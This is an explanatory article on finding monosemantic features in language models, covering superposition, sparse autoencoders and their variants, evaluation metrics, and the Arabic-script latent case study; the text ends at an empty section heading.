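# Monosemantic Features in Large Language Models: Finding Concept Features and Tracing Them to Training Data

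## What is a monosemantic feature, and why is a single neuron rarely one?

A monosemantic feature is a direction in a language model's internal activity that responds to one understandable concept, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. Researchers look for these features because a trained model is a very large collection of numbers with no record of what any of them stands for. Most of a model's individual artificial neurons, the obvious place to start looking, seem to mix several unrelated concepts, so much of the research on features is an attempt to separate them.

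### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard", which is one token when a space precedes it and otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

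Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there, so that at any token

vector after layer i = vector after layer i−1 + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes back into it.

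Neurons sit inside the MLP. Each one takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result is the neuron's activation on that token, and a neuron with a high activation "fires". (More loosely, activations are all the numbers a model computes at a given layer and token.)

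There is a reason to expect meaning in individual neurons rather than in individual coordinates of the residual stream. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, whereas one could rotate the whole residual stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a model with identical outputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore call the neurons a "privileged basis" in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but they note that this only encourages features to line up with neurons, and often they don't.

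Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Even the tiny model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), with one layer and 512 neurons, was trained on 100 billion tokens of a public collection called The Pile. Fine-tuning continues the training on further examples, usually far fewer, that someone has chosen to shape the model's behaviour. Anything found inside a commercial model may reflect both stages. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), for instance, searched for features in the fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet rather than the pretrained one.

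### Neurons that mix concepts

One of the 512 neurons in the small model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Other neurons in the model were also hard to explain. Bricken and colleagues had one member of their team score how well he could explain neurons and the units their own method had found, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even form a hypothesis about it. The sample was small and the model unusually simple, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

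Polysemanticity is easy to miss because the natural way to study a neuron is to read the texts on which it fires most strongly. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in an early layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model, that fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". When they ran the model over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest examples came from German words beginning "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 examples would have thought the neuron detected a single German fragment.

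Some neurons come close to representing a single concept. In the Pythia models, the same group found neurons that fire on French text and on code in the programming language Go. Switching off the French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model raised the prediction error on French passages by 8% on average and barely changed it on other text. In a model about a hundred times larger, switching off one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. The group still would not call these neurons proven cases, because proof would require defining what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

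More recent work has been more favourable to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of its behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is"). This shows how few neurons the behaviour needs, but not whether each neuron stands for one thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested that more directly in Gemma 3 4B by comparing neurons with the units of a transcoder, a learned substitute for the MLP in which few units are active at once. The neurons were about as interpretable as the transcoder's units on their strongest activations, but noticeably less so across the full range of activations. Neurons also did badly on fine-grained concepts. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases,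 the example that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder unit contained the right phrase about 76% of the time, while the one that most strongly activated the best-matching neuron almost never did.

Single neurons are rarely monosemantic if the term requires a neuron to represent one concept whenever it is active, but "rarely" is probably too strong if only the neuron's strongest activations count.

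### Features as directions

The alternative to a neuron is a direction, a fixed mixture of many neurons or of many coordinates of the residual stream. To measure how strongly a direction is present, one multiplies each coordinate of the activation vector by the matching coordinate of the direction and adds the products. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent features in this way. Elhage and colleagues split it into two parts: that one can describe a model's activations in terms of features that make sense independently of one another, and that each feature corresponds to a direction. If both hold, the activation vector is approximately a sum,

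activation ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …,

where d₁ is the direction of the first feature, x₁ is how strongly that feature is present, and so on. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from features to activations, has to be linear.

The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". This supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) disputes it, arguing that because networks are nonlinear, describing them in terms of directions will give only a partial understanding of how they work. Some features may also need more than one direction. Much of the research on extracting features assumes linearity and would be flawed if that assumption turned out to be wrong.

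It also helps to distinguish a concept that people have, a feature that the model represents, and a latent that a tool reports, though the literature often conflates them.

A model may not sort text by the concepts people use, such as "French", "passive verb" and "apostrophe". Gurnee and colleagues looked for passive verbs in a larger Pythia model and found a neuron that fires on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and certain participles, so it doesn't quite match the grammatical category. Elhage and colleagues therefore avoid defining a feature as something humans understand. A model that predicts protein folding, for example, might rely on a chemical structure nobody has noticed yet. Their working definition, which they concede is slightly circular, is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

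A latent is one unit of a dictionary, the set of directions that an extraction method has learned. The usual method is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units at a time. Many papers, including one by Templeton and colleagues, call these units "features". This is convenient, but it assumes that each latent is a feature, which needs evidence.

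A latent can fail to match a feature of the model in more than one way. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a latent that fires only on apostrophes, though not on all of them; others fire on the apostrophe in "we'll" or in "don't". Either the model has several apostrophe features or the tool has split one feature into several latents, and we can't tell which from the latents alone. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained model, destroying whatever it had learned, and applied the same tool. It still returned latents, many of which fired neatly on a single token such as "span" or "file", so a tidy latent on its own is weak evidence of a learned feature. The remaining latents mostly made no sense to them, which is some evidence that the richer latents of the original model reflect learning.

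### Superposition

The leading explanation for why training produces polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with d. The overlap causes interference, which means that activating one feature looks like slightly activating others.

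Three features in a plane are enough to see how this works. Give them the directions

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.866), d3 = (−0.5, −0.866),

which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, at strength 2. The activation vector is (2, 0). Reading it along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. The first number is right and the other two are interference, since features 2 and 3 are absent. A threshold at zero, which is what a ReLU supplies, turns the readings into 2, 0 and 0, and the interference is gone. Two dimensions have stored three features without error.

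The trick fails once features are active together:

| Active features | Activation vector | Readings along d1, d2, d3 | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Feature 1 at strength 2, feature 2 at strength 1 | (1.5, 0.866) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| All three at strength 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Feature 2 disappears from the readings in the second row, and all the features disappear in the third. The usefulness of this arrangement therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each is active half of the time, independently of the others, 57% of the inputs with any active feature have at least two, but this share drops to about 1% if each is active 1% of the time. Superposition is therefore workable when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Sparsity is plausible for language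 because most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King or with music.

The example also shows how polysemantic neurons arise. Suppose the two axes of the plane are neurons whose activations can be negative, as they can in many current models. The first neuron's activation is 2 when only feature 1 is present at strength 2, and −1 when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is present at that strength. The second neuron responds to features 2 and 3 with opposite signs. Both neurons therefore respond to more than one feature, even though each feature has its own direction.

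Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements through training. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it through a ReLU. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap positively, so a threshold at zero no longer removes all of the interference, and the network learned a small negative offset that reduces it. The same network without the ReLU never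 stored more features than it had dimensions.

These networks are tiny and their features synthetic, and the same researchers say it is very unclear what carries over to real models. The closest anyone has come to observing superposition in a real model is a study by Gurnee and colleagues of how Pythia models represent "social security", a phrase whose meaning its two words do not give separately. They found three neurons in one early layer that all fire on the phrase. Each also fires on many other things, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. As superposition predicts, the phrase is represented by a direction across several neurons rather than by a neuron of its own.

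Superposition may not be the whole explanation. Bricken and colleagues point out that a neuron can be polysemantic without it, and give the example of a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The model sees four equally common kinds of context, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among the other three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. They concluded, partly from failed attempts to train models with monosemantic neurons, that redesigning the network would not remove polysemanticity, and that it was more promising to leave the model as it is and look for feature directions after training.

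Can anyone identify those directions from the activations alone, and distinguish a feature of the model from a product of the tool? If so, the next question is where a feature came from. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of that one-layer model's training tokens, yet the search found a latent that responds to it. The passages that activate the latent show what it detects, but not which training documents produced it or whether a somewhat different collection would have produced it too.

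## How does a sparse autoencoder extract features?

Dictionary learning is the problem of recovering a model's feature directions from its activation vectors alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses this problem with one hidden layer, which is much wider than the input vectors because superposition lets a model represent more features than it has dimensions. Researchers train the SAE after the language model is finished and don't change the language model's weights. They need no labelled examples of concepts, so an SAE can find features that nobody thought to look for.

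### From a layer to a dictionary

The first step is to choose which of the model's activations to train the autoencoder on. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is narrower than the MLP's hidden layer, so the autoencoder needs less compute. They also hoped to reduce the effect of cross-layer superposition, where a feature is split across several layers. An autoencoder trained on one layer's output would capture only that layer's piece of the feature, whereas the residual stream contains the sum of the outputs of all the layers so far.

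Later projects often train SAEs on every layer instead of choosing one. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. The layer does affect the result. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) applied SAEs to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found the middle layer harder to reconstruct than the early and late ones.

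The next step is to run the model over a large body of text and save the activation vector at the chosen place for every token. This takes serious engineering for a big model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026) describes how the company did it for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. The vectors from a single layer for 3 billion tokens filled about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would have taken about a year, but Goodfire modified the software that serves the model and finished overnight.

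Researchers then rescale the vectors, because their typical length can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and the same training settings would not suit every layer. Many also discard the longest vectors, which would otherwise dominate the squared error. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found most of these outliers in two of Alibaba's Qwen models, especially at the first token of a sequence. The dictionary cannot capture what the model represents in the discarded vectors.

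Now the SAE itself can be trained. Write x for the activation vector at one token. The encoder computes the activation of each latent,

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is a learned direction, eᵢ · x is the reading of x along it, and bᵢ is a learned offset. The decoder rebuilds the vector from these activations,

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + c.

The directions dᵢ make up the dictionary, M is the number of latents, and c is a learned vector that does not depend on the input. Training adjusts all the directions and offsets to reduce the average, over many tokens, of

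loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M).

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, increases with the latents' activations, and λ sets its weight. Without this penalty, an SAE with more latents than coordinates could copy its input, and there would be no reason to expect the latents to mean anything. The hope is that the few directions that describe the activations with the smallest penalty are also the ones the model uses. The loss doesn't measure whether the latents are meaningful or what the model does with the vector afterwards.

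Training could halve the penalty without making the activations sparser or changing the reconstruction, by halving every fᵢ and doubling the length of every dᵢ. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. McDougall and colleagues instead reset every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step.

After training, researchers run the model over text again and collect the passages on which each latent is active. A person or another language model then writes a short description of what the passages have in common. Each description is a hypothesis that still needs testing. Neuronpedia is a public site where users can browse the results and search over 50 million latents and other vectors.

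### What the encoder can miss

The three directions in the plane from the previous section show how an SAE can have the right dictionary and still report the wrong features. Suppose training has found d1, d2 and d3 exactly, and that all the offsets are zero. Take the earlier case of feature 1 at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1, so

x = 2d1 + d2 = (1.5, 0.866).

Let the encoder use the same three directions as the decoder, which is how McDougall and colleagues start their training. As before, feature 2 disappears, and the code is (1.5, 0, 0). With λ = 0.1, this code compares badly with the true strengths:

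| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0, 0), from the encoder | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| (2, 1, 0), the true strengths | (1.5, 0.866) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (1.9, 0.9, 0), the lowest loss possible | (1.45, 0.779) | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The error comes from the encoder, because the dictionary can reconstruct the input perfectly and the true code has a third of the loss of the encoder's code. Feature 1 points partly away from feature 2, so it contributes −1 to feature 2's reading, which cancels the +1 from feature 2 itself.

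Further training can move the encoder's directions away from the decoder's. For this input, e1 = (1, 0.577) and e2 = (0, 1.155) would correctly give 2 and 1. But if feature 3 replaces feature 2 at the same strength, x becomes (1.5, −0.866), and the new e1 gives 1 instead of 2. The correction that feature 1 needs depends on which other feature is present, and one weighted sum followed by a ReLU can't make both corrections.

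A slower method could find the right code for each of these inputs by repeatedly adjusting the strengths until the loss stopped falling. Doing this for billions of tokens takes a lot of compute, so SAEs use a single formula for all of them. The resulting shortfall is usually called the amortisation gap. The example exaggerates this gap because directions in a space of several thousand dimensions can overlap far less than these do, though there are also far more of them. Still, a feature may be active in the model at a given token even when its latent is inactive.

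### Repairs to the original design

The last row of the table shows a different fault, called shrinkage, which would remain even with a perfect encoder. The code with the lowest loss is a weaker copy of the true one, with each strength reduced by 0.1. The L1 penalty is proportional to strength, so reducing the true strengths slightly always lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error.

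TopK SAEs remove the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. Gao, la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI introduced them in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The encoder keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimizes only the reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the activations that remain. The encoder can still miss a feature, however. With k = 2, the encoder in the example would keep readings of 1.5 and 0, and feature 2 would still be missing.

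A fixed k also allows every token the same number of active latents, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead. With 4,096 tokens and an average of 50 latents per token, it keeps the 204,800 largest activations in the batch, so some tokens get more latents than others. Because whether a latent counts as active then depends on the other tokens in the batch, users replace this rule with a fixed threshold after training.

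JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent from the start. Readings below the threshold become zero, and readings above it stay unchanged. An ordinary ReLU with a negative offset can also remove weak interference, but it lowers strong readings by the same amount. For example, a ReLU needs an offset of −0.5 to remove interference of up to 0.5, and that offset turns a true reading of 2 into 1.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes the same interference and leaves the reading at 2.

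The penalty for a JumpReLU SAE depends on the number of active latents, not their strength, which removes the incentive for shrinkage. Using a count makes training harder, because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Training therefore uses an approximate gradient. McDougall and colleagues set a target for the number of active latents and penalise departures from it. They also penalise latents that are active too often, and a strong enough version of this penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

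Large dictionaries also have latents that almost never fire. A latent that is inactive on every training example receives no signal from the reconstruction error, so it can stay inactive. Templeton and colleagues classed a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this measure, about 2% of the latents in their smallest dictionary were dead, compared with about 65% of the 34 million in their largest, leaving roughly 12 million working latents in the latter. Some of the dead latents may have represented concepts too rare to occur in the sample. Gao and colleagues reduced the problem with an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. The Qwen team used the same method and reports that almost all of its dictionaries had a negligible number of dead latents.

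An ordinary SAE treats all latents equally, so it may split a general concept into narrow ones, or a specific latent may activate in place of a general one on some inputs that the general one should cover. To address this, a Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in a fixed order and trains several nested dictionaries at once. For example, the first thousand latents must reconstruct the activations as well as they can by themselves, so must the first four thousand, and so on up to the full set. The smaller dictionaries reconstruct best when their few latents represent broad concepts, and later latents can add detail. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) attributes the reduction in specific latents replacing general ones to this pressure towards coarse, reusable latents. The nesting allows for a hierarchy of concepts but does not show that the model itself has one.

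These designs also combine. The SAEs of *Gemma Scope 2* use JumpReLU with a version of the Matryoshka loss.

In all of these SAEs, each active latent has a strength as well as an identity, and small differences in strength could carry information unrelated to the latent's apparent concept. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested this by forcing every activation to be either 0 or 1. The average latent became easier to interpret, but the reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more. Some latents in the binary version also fired on more than half of all tokens and were uninterpretable, whereas no latent in the ordinary version fired on more than 10%. When the researchers weighted latents by how often they fired, the ordinary version was slightly more interpretable. They suggest that the uninterpretable information had moved from the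 strengths into the very frequent latents, so making the average latent easier to interpret may not have removed it.

### Measuring a dictionary

Researchers usually report three numbers for a dictionary. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and the other two measure how much is lost when so few latents are used to describe the activations.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error relative to that of a trivial method, which always predicts the average activation vector:

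FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − mean of x‖².

Explained variance is 1 − FVU. In the example above, if the average vector is zero, the encoder's code has an FVU of 0.75/3 = 25% at an L0 of 1, and the true code has an FVU of zero at an L0 of 2. Allowing more active latents generally improves the reconstruction, so comparing two designs makes sense only at a similar L0. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations with an average of fewer than 300 active latents per token, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

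Some of what is lost may not matter to the model, and a small part may matter a lot. Researchers therefore also splice the reconstruction into the running model. They replace x with x̂ at the chosen place, let the later layers continue as usual, and measure how much the model's next-token prediction loss goes up. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, also give a common way of turning this rise into a percentage:

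recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

The percentage can make a dictionary look better than it is, because replacing a layer's activations with zeros usually makes the model's predictions much worse. Suppose the original loss is 2.5 and rises to 2.6 with the reconstruction and to 10.5 with zeros. The dictionary has recovered 98.75% of the difference between using zeros and using the original activations. Yet a rise of 0.1 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens has fallen by almost 10%. Gao and colleagues found that when they replaced a layer's activations in GPT-4 with their largest dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

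The measures can also disagree. McDougall and colleagues found roughly the same FVU at all three places they studied in each layer, but replacing the activations with their reconstruction hurt the model's predictions more in the residual stream than at the attention or MLP outputs. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, while each of the other two carries only a single component's contribution.

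For a few of their dictionaries, they added a short final stage of training that also rewards predictions close to the original model's. This trains the latents to capture what matters for the output. But because the SAE is then trained partly to keep the rise in loss small, a small rise is weaker evidence that it has described the activations well.

Zeng and colleagues report that in Llama 3.2 1B, their reconstructions lowered the prediction loss by 0.20, while a standard TopK SAE with the same number of active latents raised it by 0.10. Their method picks the most influential layer separately for each token and replaces the activation there. They argue that this removes parts of the activation that don't help prediction. But in their main experiments, the choice of layer depends on the correct next token, even though, as they point out, the activation being replaced comes only from the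 preceding text. The result therefore doesn't establish that the sparse version predicts better in ordinary use, when the correct next token is unknown.

None of these numbers measures whether a latent represents a single concept. McDougall and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to reliably measure a dictionary's quality. Templeton and colleagues used their training loss only as a proxy for quality and had little confidence that it was the best one.

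### From 512 neurons to a trillion parameters

The first SAEs for language models were small. Cunningham and colleagues, in the 2023 paper that reported the apostrophe latents, worked on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the 512 neurons of their one-layer model and focused on one with 4,096 latents. It was unclear whether the method would work on models in practical use until 2024, when Templeton and colleagues, and soon afterwards Gao and colleagues, applied it to commercial models.

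| Work | Model and place | Latents in a dictionary | Text used to train the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues (2023) | Pythia-70M and 410M, mainly the residual stream | A small multiple of the vector's width, which is 512 in the smaller model | The Pile |
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | One-layer model, MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion tokens of The Pile |
| Templeton and colleagues (2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle of the residual stream | About 1, 4 and 34 million | A text-only dataset |
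| Gao and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4, late in the residual stream | Up to 16 million | 40 billion tokens |
| McDougall and colleagues (2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B, every layer | 16,000 to 256,000, and up to 1 million at four layers | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text |
| *Qwen-Scope* (2026) | Seven Qwen models of up to 35B, every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 | The Qwen team's own pretraining data |

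Larger dictionaries take more computing power to train because they have more latents, and each latent needs enough examples. Templeton and colleagues found that the loss fell roughly as a power law as they used more computing power. The best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, at least over the range they tested.

Since then, open releases have grown more by covering more layers and models than by enlarging single dictionaries. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), says that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Google DeepMind believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab at the time. *Qwen-Scope* is smaller, with 544 dictionaries totaling about 250 billion parameters, estimated from their listed widths. Even so, one full set of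 dictionaries for its 1.7-billion-parameter model has more than twice as many parameters as the model.

Other 2026 projects each exceeded *Qwen-Scope* in one respect. *SAE Interprets MoE* used dictionaries of 1,048,576 latents, eight times as wide as the widest in *Qwen-Scope*, but only at three layers of one model. Goodfire studied a far larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, but used activations from only one layer. Of the dictionaries whose widths have been published, none is as wide as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

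### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE shows what is present at one place in the model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it takes an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. For example, one of its latents might respond to the name of a city and write the country into the residual stream. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, a latent's direct effect on a latent in a later layer becomes linear, so they can calculate how much each earlier latent contributed to the later one.

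Part of what an MLP does may be linear, and an ordinary transcoder uses latents to represent that part. A skip transcoder instead captures it with a learned linear function of the input, which it adds to its output. Quirke and colleagues cite earlier work in which this addition improved reconstruction without reducing interpretability, and in which transcoders with and without it produced more interpretable latents on average than SAEs did.

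A crosscoder reconstructs the activations at several places at once. Each latent has a single activation but a separate decoder direction for each place, and the training loss sums the reconstruction errors. The places may be different layers, which helps with features that a model spreads across layers. *Gemma Scope 2* includes crosscoders of this kind for four layers of each model, where each latent takes its input from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones. It also includes cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models, which apply the same idea to the MLPs' computations.

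The places may also be different models, or different checkpoints of one model, meaning copies saved during training. If a latent has a long decoder direction in a late checkpoint and one close to zero in an early checkpoint, the model probably acquired the feature in between. Because the latents are shared, there is no need to match up those of two separately trained SAEs. However, *SharedSAE* (2026) reports that earlier dictionaries of this kind rebuild activations less well when only one of the models is available to select the latents, and that a new model can't be added while keeping the dictionary fixed. *SharedSAE* trains each model to select the shared latents on its own, which makes it possible to use one model alone or to add a new one without changing the dictionary.

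### The dictionary's own training data

The last column of the table above lists the text each dictionary was trained on, which can differ from the text the model was trained on. Quirke and colleagues used each model's original corpus, but for one model, whose data mixture had changed during pretraining, they used only the final mixture. Zeng and colleagues used about 100 million tokens of OpenWebText2, a public collection of web pages, to study a Llama model that Meta had trained on other data. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from two public datasets and had the models write the replies. They then continued training their dictionaries for the pretrained models on these chats, so the chat dictionaries reflect both the chats and the text used to train the earlier dictionaries.

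A document can therefore shape the model's feature, the SAE latent that corresponds to it, or both. For example, if researchers removed all Arabic from the SAE's training data but left the model alone, the model would represent Arabic as before, but the SAE would be unlikely to learn a latent for it. Someone searching the latents might wrongly conclude that the model had no Arabic feature. If researchers instead removed Arabic from the model's training data but kept it in the SAE's, the model could not have learned the script, but the SAE might still learn a latent for it, because Arabic characters enter the model as distinct tokens with distinct vectors. Bricken and colleagues found single-token latents even after shuffling their model's weights, which suggests that this could happen.

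The amount of text also affects which features the dictionary can learn. A phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about 100,000 times in a pretraining corpus of a trillion tokens, but only about 10 times in the 100 million tokens that Zeng and colleagues used. The model may therefore have learned the phrase well even though the dictionary had very few examples of it.

To find out how a document affected a model's feature, researchers have to train the model without that document but keep the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) training corpus the same. If they removed the document from both corpora, a latent could disappear either because the model didn't learn the feature or because the SAE didn't see the text it needed to find it. Even when the SAE's corpus is fixed, a new SAE trained on the altered model may differ for reasons unrelated to the document. This is one argument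 for training a single crosscoder on both versions of the model.

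## What shows that a feature tracks a concept in context?

To describe a latent as "Arabic script" is to claim that the text is in Arabic script whenever the latent is active. Researchers call this specificity, or precision. The description may also imply the reverse, that the latent is active whenever the text is in Arabic script, which is called sensitivity, or recall.

A latent can have high precision but low recall. Suppose it fires on 1,000 tokens, 950 of them about some concept, while the concept occurs on 5,000 tokens in all. Its precision is 950/1,000, or 95%, and its recall is 950/5,000, or 19%. The latent will look almost perfect to anyone who reads only a list of the tokens it fires on, because the 4,050 tokens it misses aren't on the list.

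Both measures compare text with activations without changing the model, so they show what a latent responds to but not whether the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the latent's activation. For example, when Templeton and colleagues increased the activation of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

### The Arabic-script latent

Measuring precision or recall requires some independent way to tell where the concept occurs. This is easy for Arabic script, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic characters in a few blocks. Bricken and colleagues used these blocks to build a proxy for the concept. It scores a string of tokens s by

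score = log [P(s | Arabic) / P(s)] = log [P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)],

where the two forms are equal by Bayes' rule. P(Arabic) is how common the script is overall, about 0.13% of tokens. P(Arabic | s) is 1 if every character in the string belongs to an Arabic block and one in ten billion if any character doesn't. With natural logarithms, the score is about 6.6 in the first case and −16.4 in the other, so the proxy rarely leaves much doubt. Some tokens are only part of a character, and for these the researchers sampled places where the token occurs and counted how often the text was Arabic. Each token then gets the highest score of any string that ends with it.

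By this measure, Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, more than 600 times its share of the training text. The percentage was 25% when the latent was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5.

The latent was worse at catching all Arabic text. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". When the tokenizer had split a character into two tokens, the latent typically fired only on the second. Another Arabic latent fired on exactly the missed cases of "al-", and a third fired on the first tokens of split characters. The recall of a single latent can therefore understate how well the dictionary covers a concept. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activation and the proxy (with negative scores set to zero) was 0.74, which is substantial but combines false alarms and misses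 in one number.

Errors in the proxy also cause some of the disagreement. The Arabic proxy, for example, counts punctuation as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. The same researchers looked at cases where a latent for DNA sequences disagreed with its proxy, and the latent was right in all but two of them. In one case, the proxy had rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. A latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, had a correlation of only 0.38 with its proxy. They think this is mostly because the proxy also accepts hexadecimal numbers, which have their own latent.

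The Arabic latent probably could not have been found by examining neurons one at a time. A search of the 512 neurons found only one with any Arabic script among its 20 strongest examples, and 18 of those examples were in English, one in Cyrillic and one in Arabic. The neuron whose activations best matched the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a tiny part. The latent's direction was also spread across many neurons, 27 of which had coefficients of at least 0.1 in size.

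This is probably the most complete observational case for any latent, but Bricken and colleagues chose it because it was easy to check. Sarcasm and text about fantasy games are harder to check because no Unicode block identifies them.

### Why the strongest examples look so clean

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading its max-activating examples, the passages on which it fires most strongly. A reader who sees only these can miss the latent's weaker activations on other text. For the Arabic latent, if 98% of strong activations are on Arabic text, a reader who looks at 20 of them has about a two-in-three chance of seeing only Arabic. In 20 examples drawn from all of the latent's activations, about four would not be Arabic, and in 20 of the weakest, about 15 would not be.

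The same problem made the Pythia neuron look like a detector of a single German fragment. Bricken and colleagues avoided it in their blind comparison of latents and neurons by dividing each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and having their annotator score the intervals separately. He scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, so the advantage of latents doesn't depend on looking only at the strongest activations. Still, stronger activations fitted the descriptions better than weaker ones.

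Weak activations have several possible explanations. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength may represent the model's confidence, or that a latent fires weakly on things merely related to its concept. Interference from other features or a badly learned direction could also cause weak activations. Or the description could be slightly wrong, with the error showing up mostly in borderline cases. The activations alone don't show which explanation is right. A latent that fires weakly on related landmarks may be working properly, whereas weak firing caused by interference falsely indicates that the concept is present.

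It is also unclear how much weak activations matter. Most of the Arabic latent's total activation came from Arabic text, even counting its weak activations on other text. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so these false positives have little effect. This argument is weaker for deeper models. Setting weak activations to zero, as a JumpReLU does, can make a latent more specific with little increase in reconstruction error. But it also loses some recall, because a quarter of even the Arabic latent's weakest activations were on Arabic text.

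### Bridges and bugs

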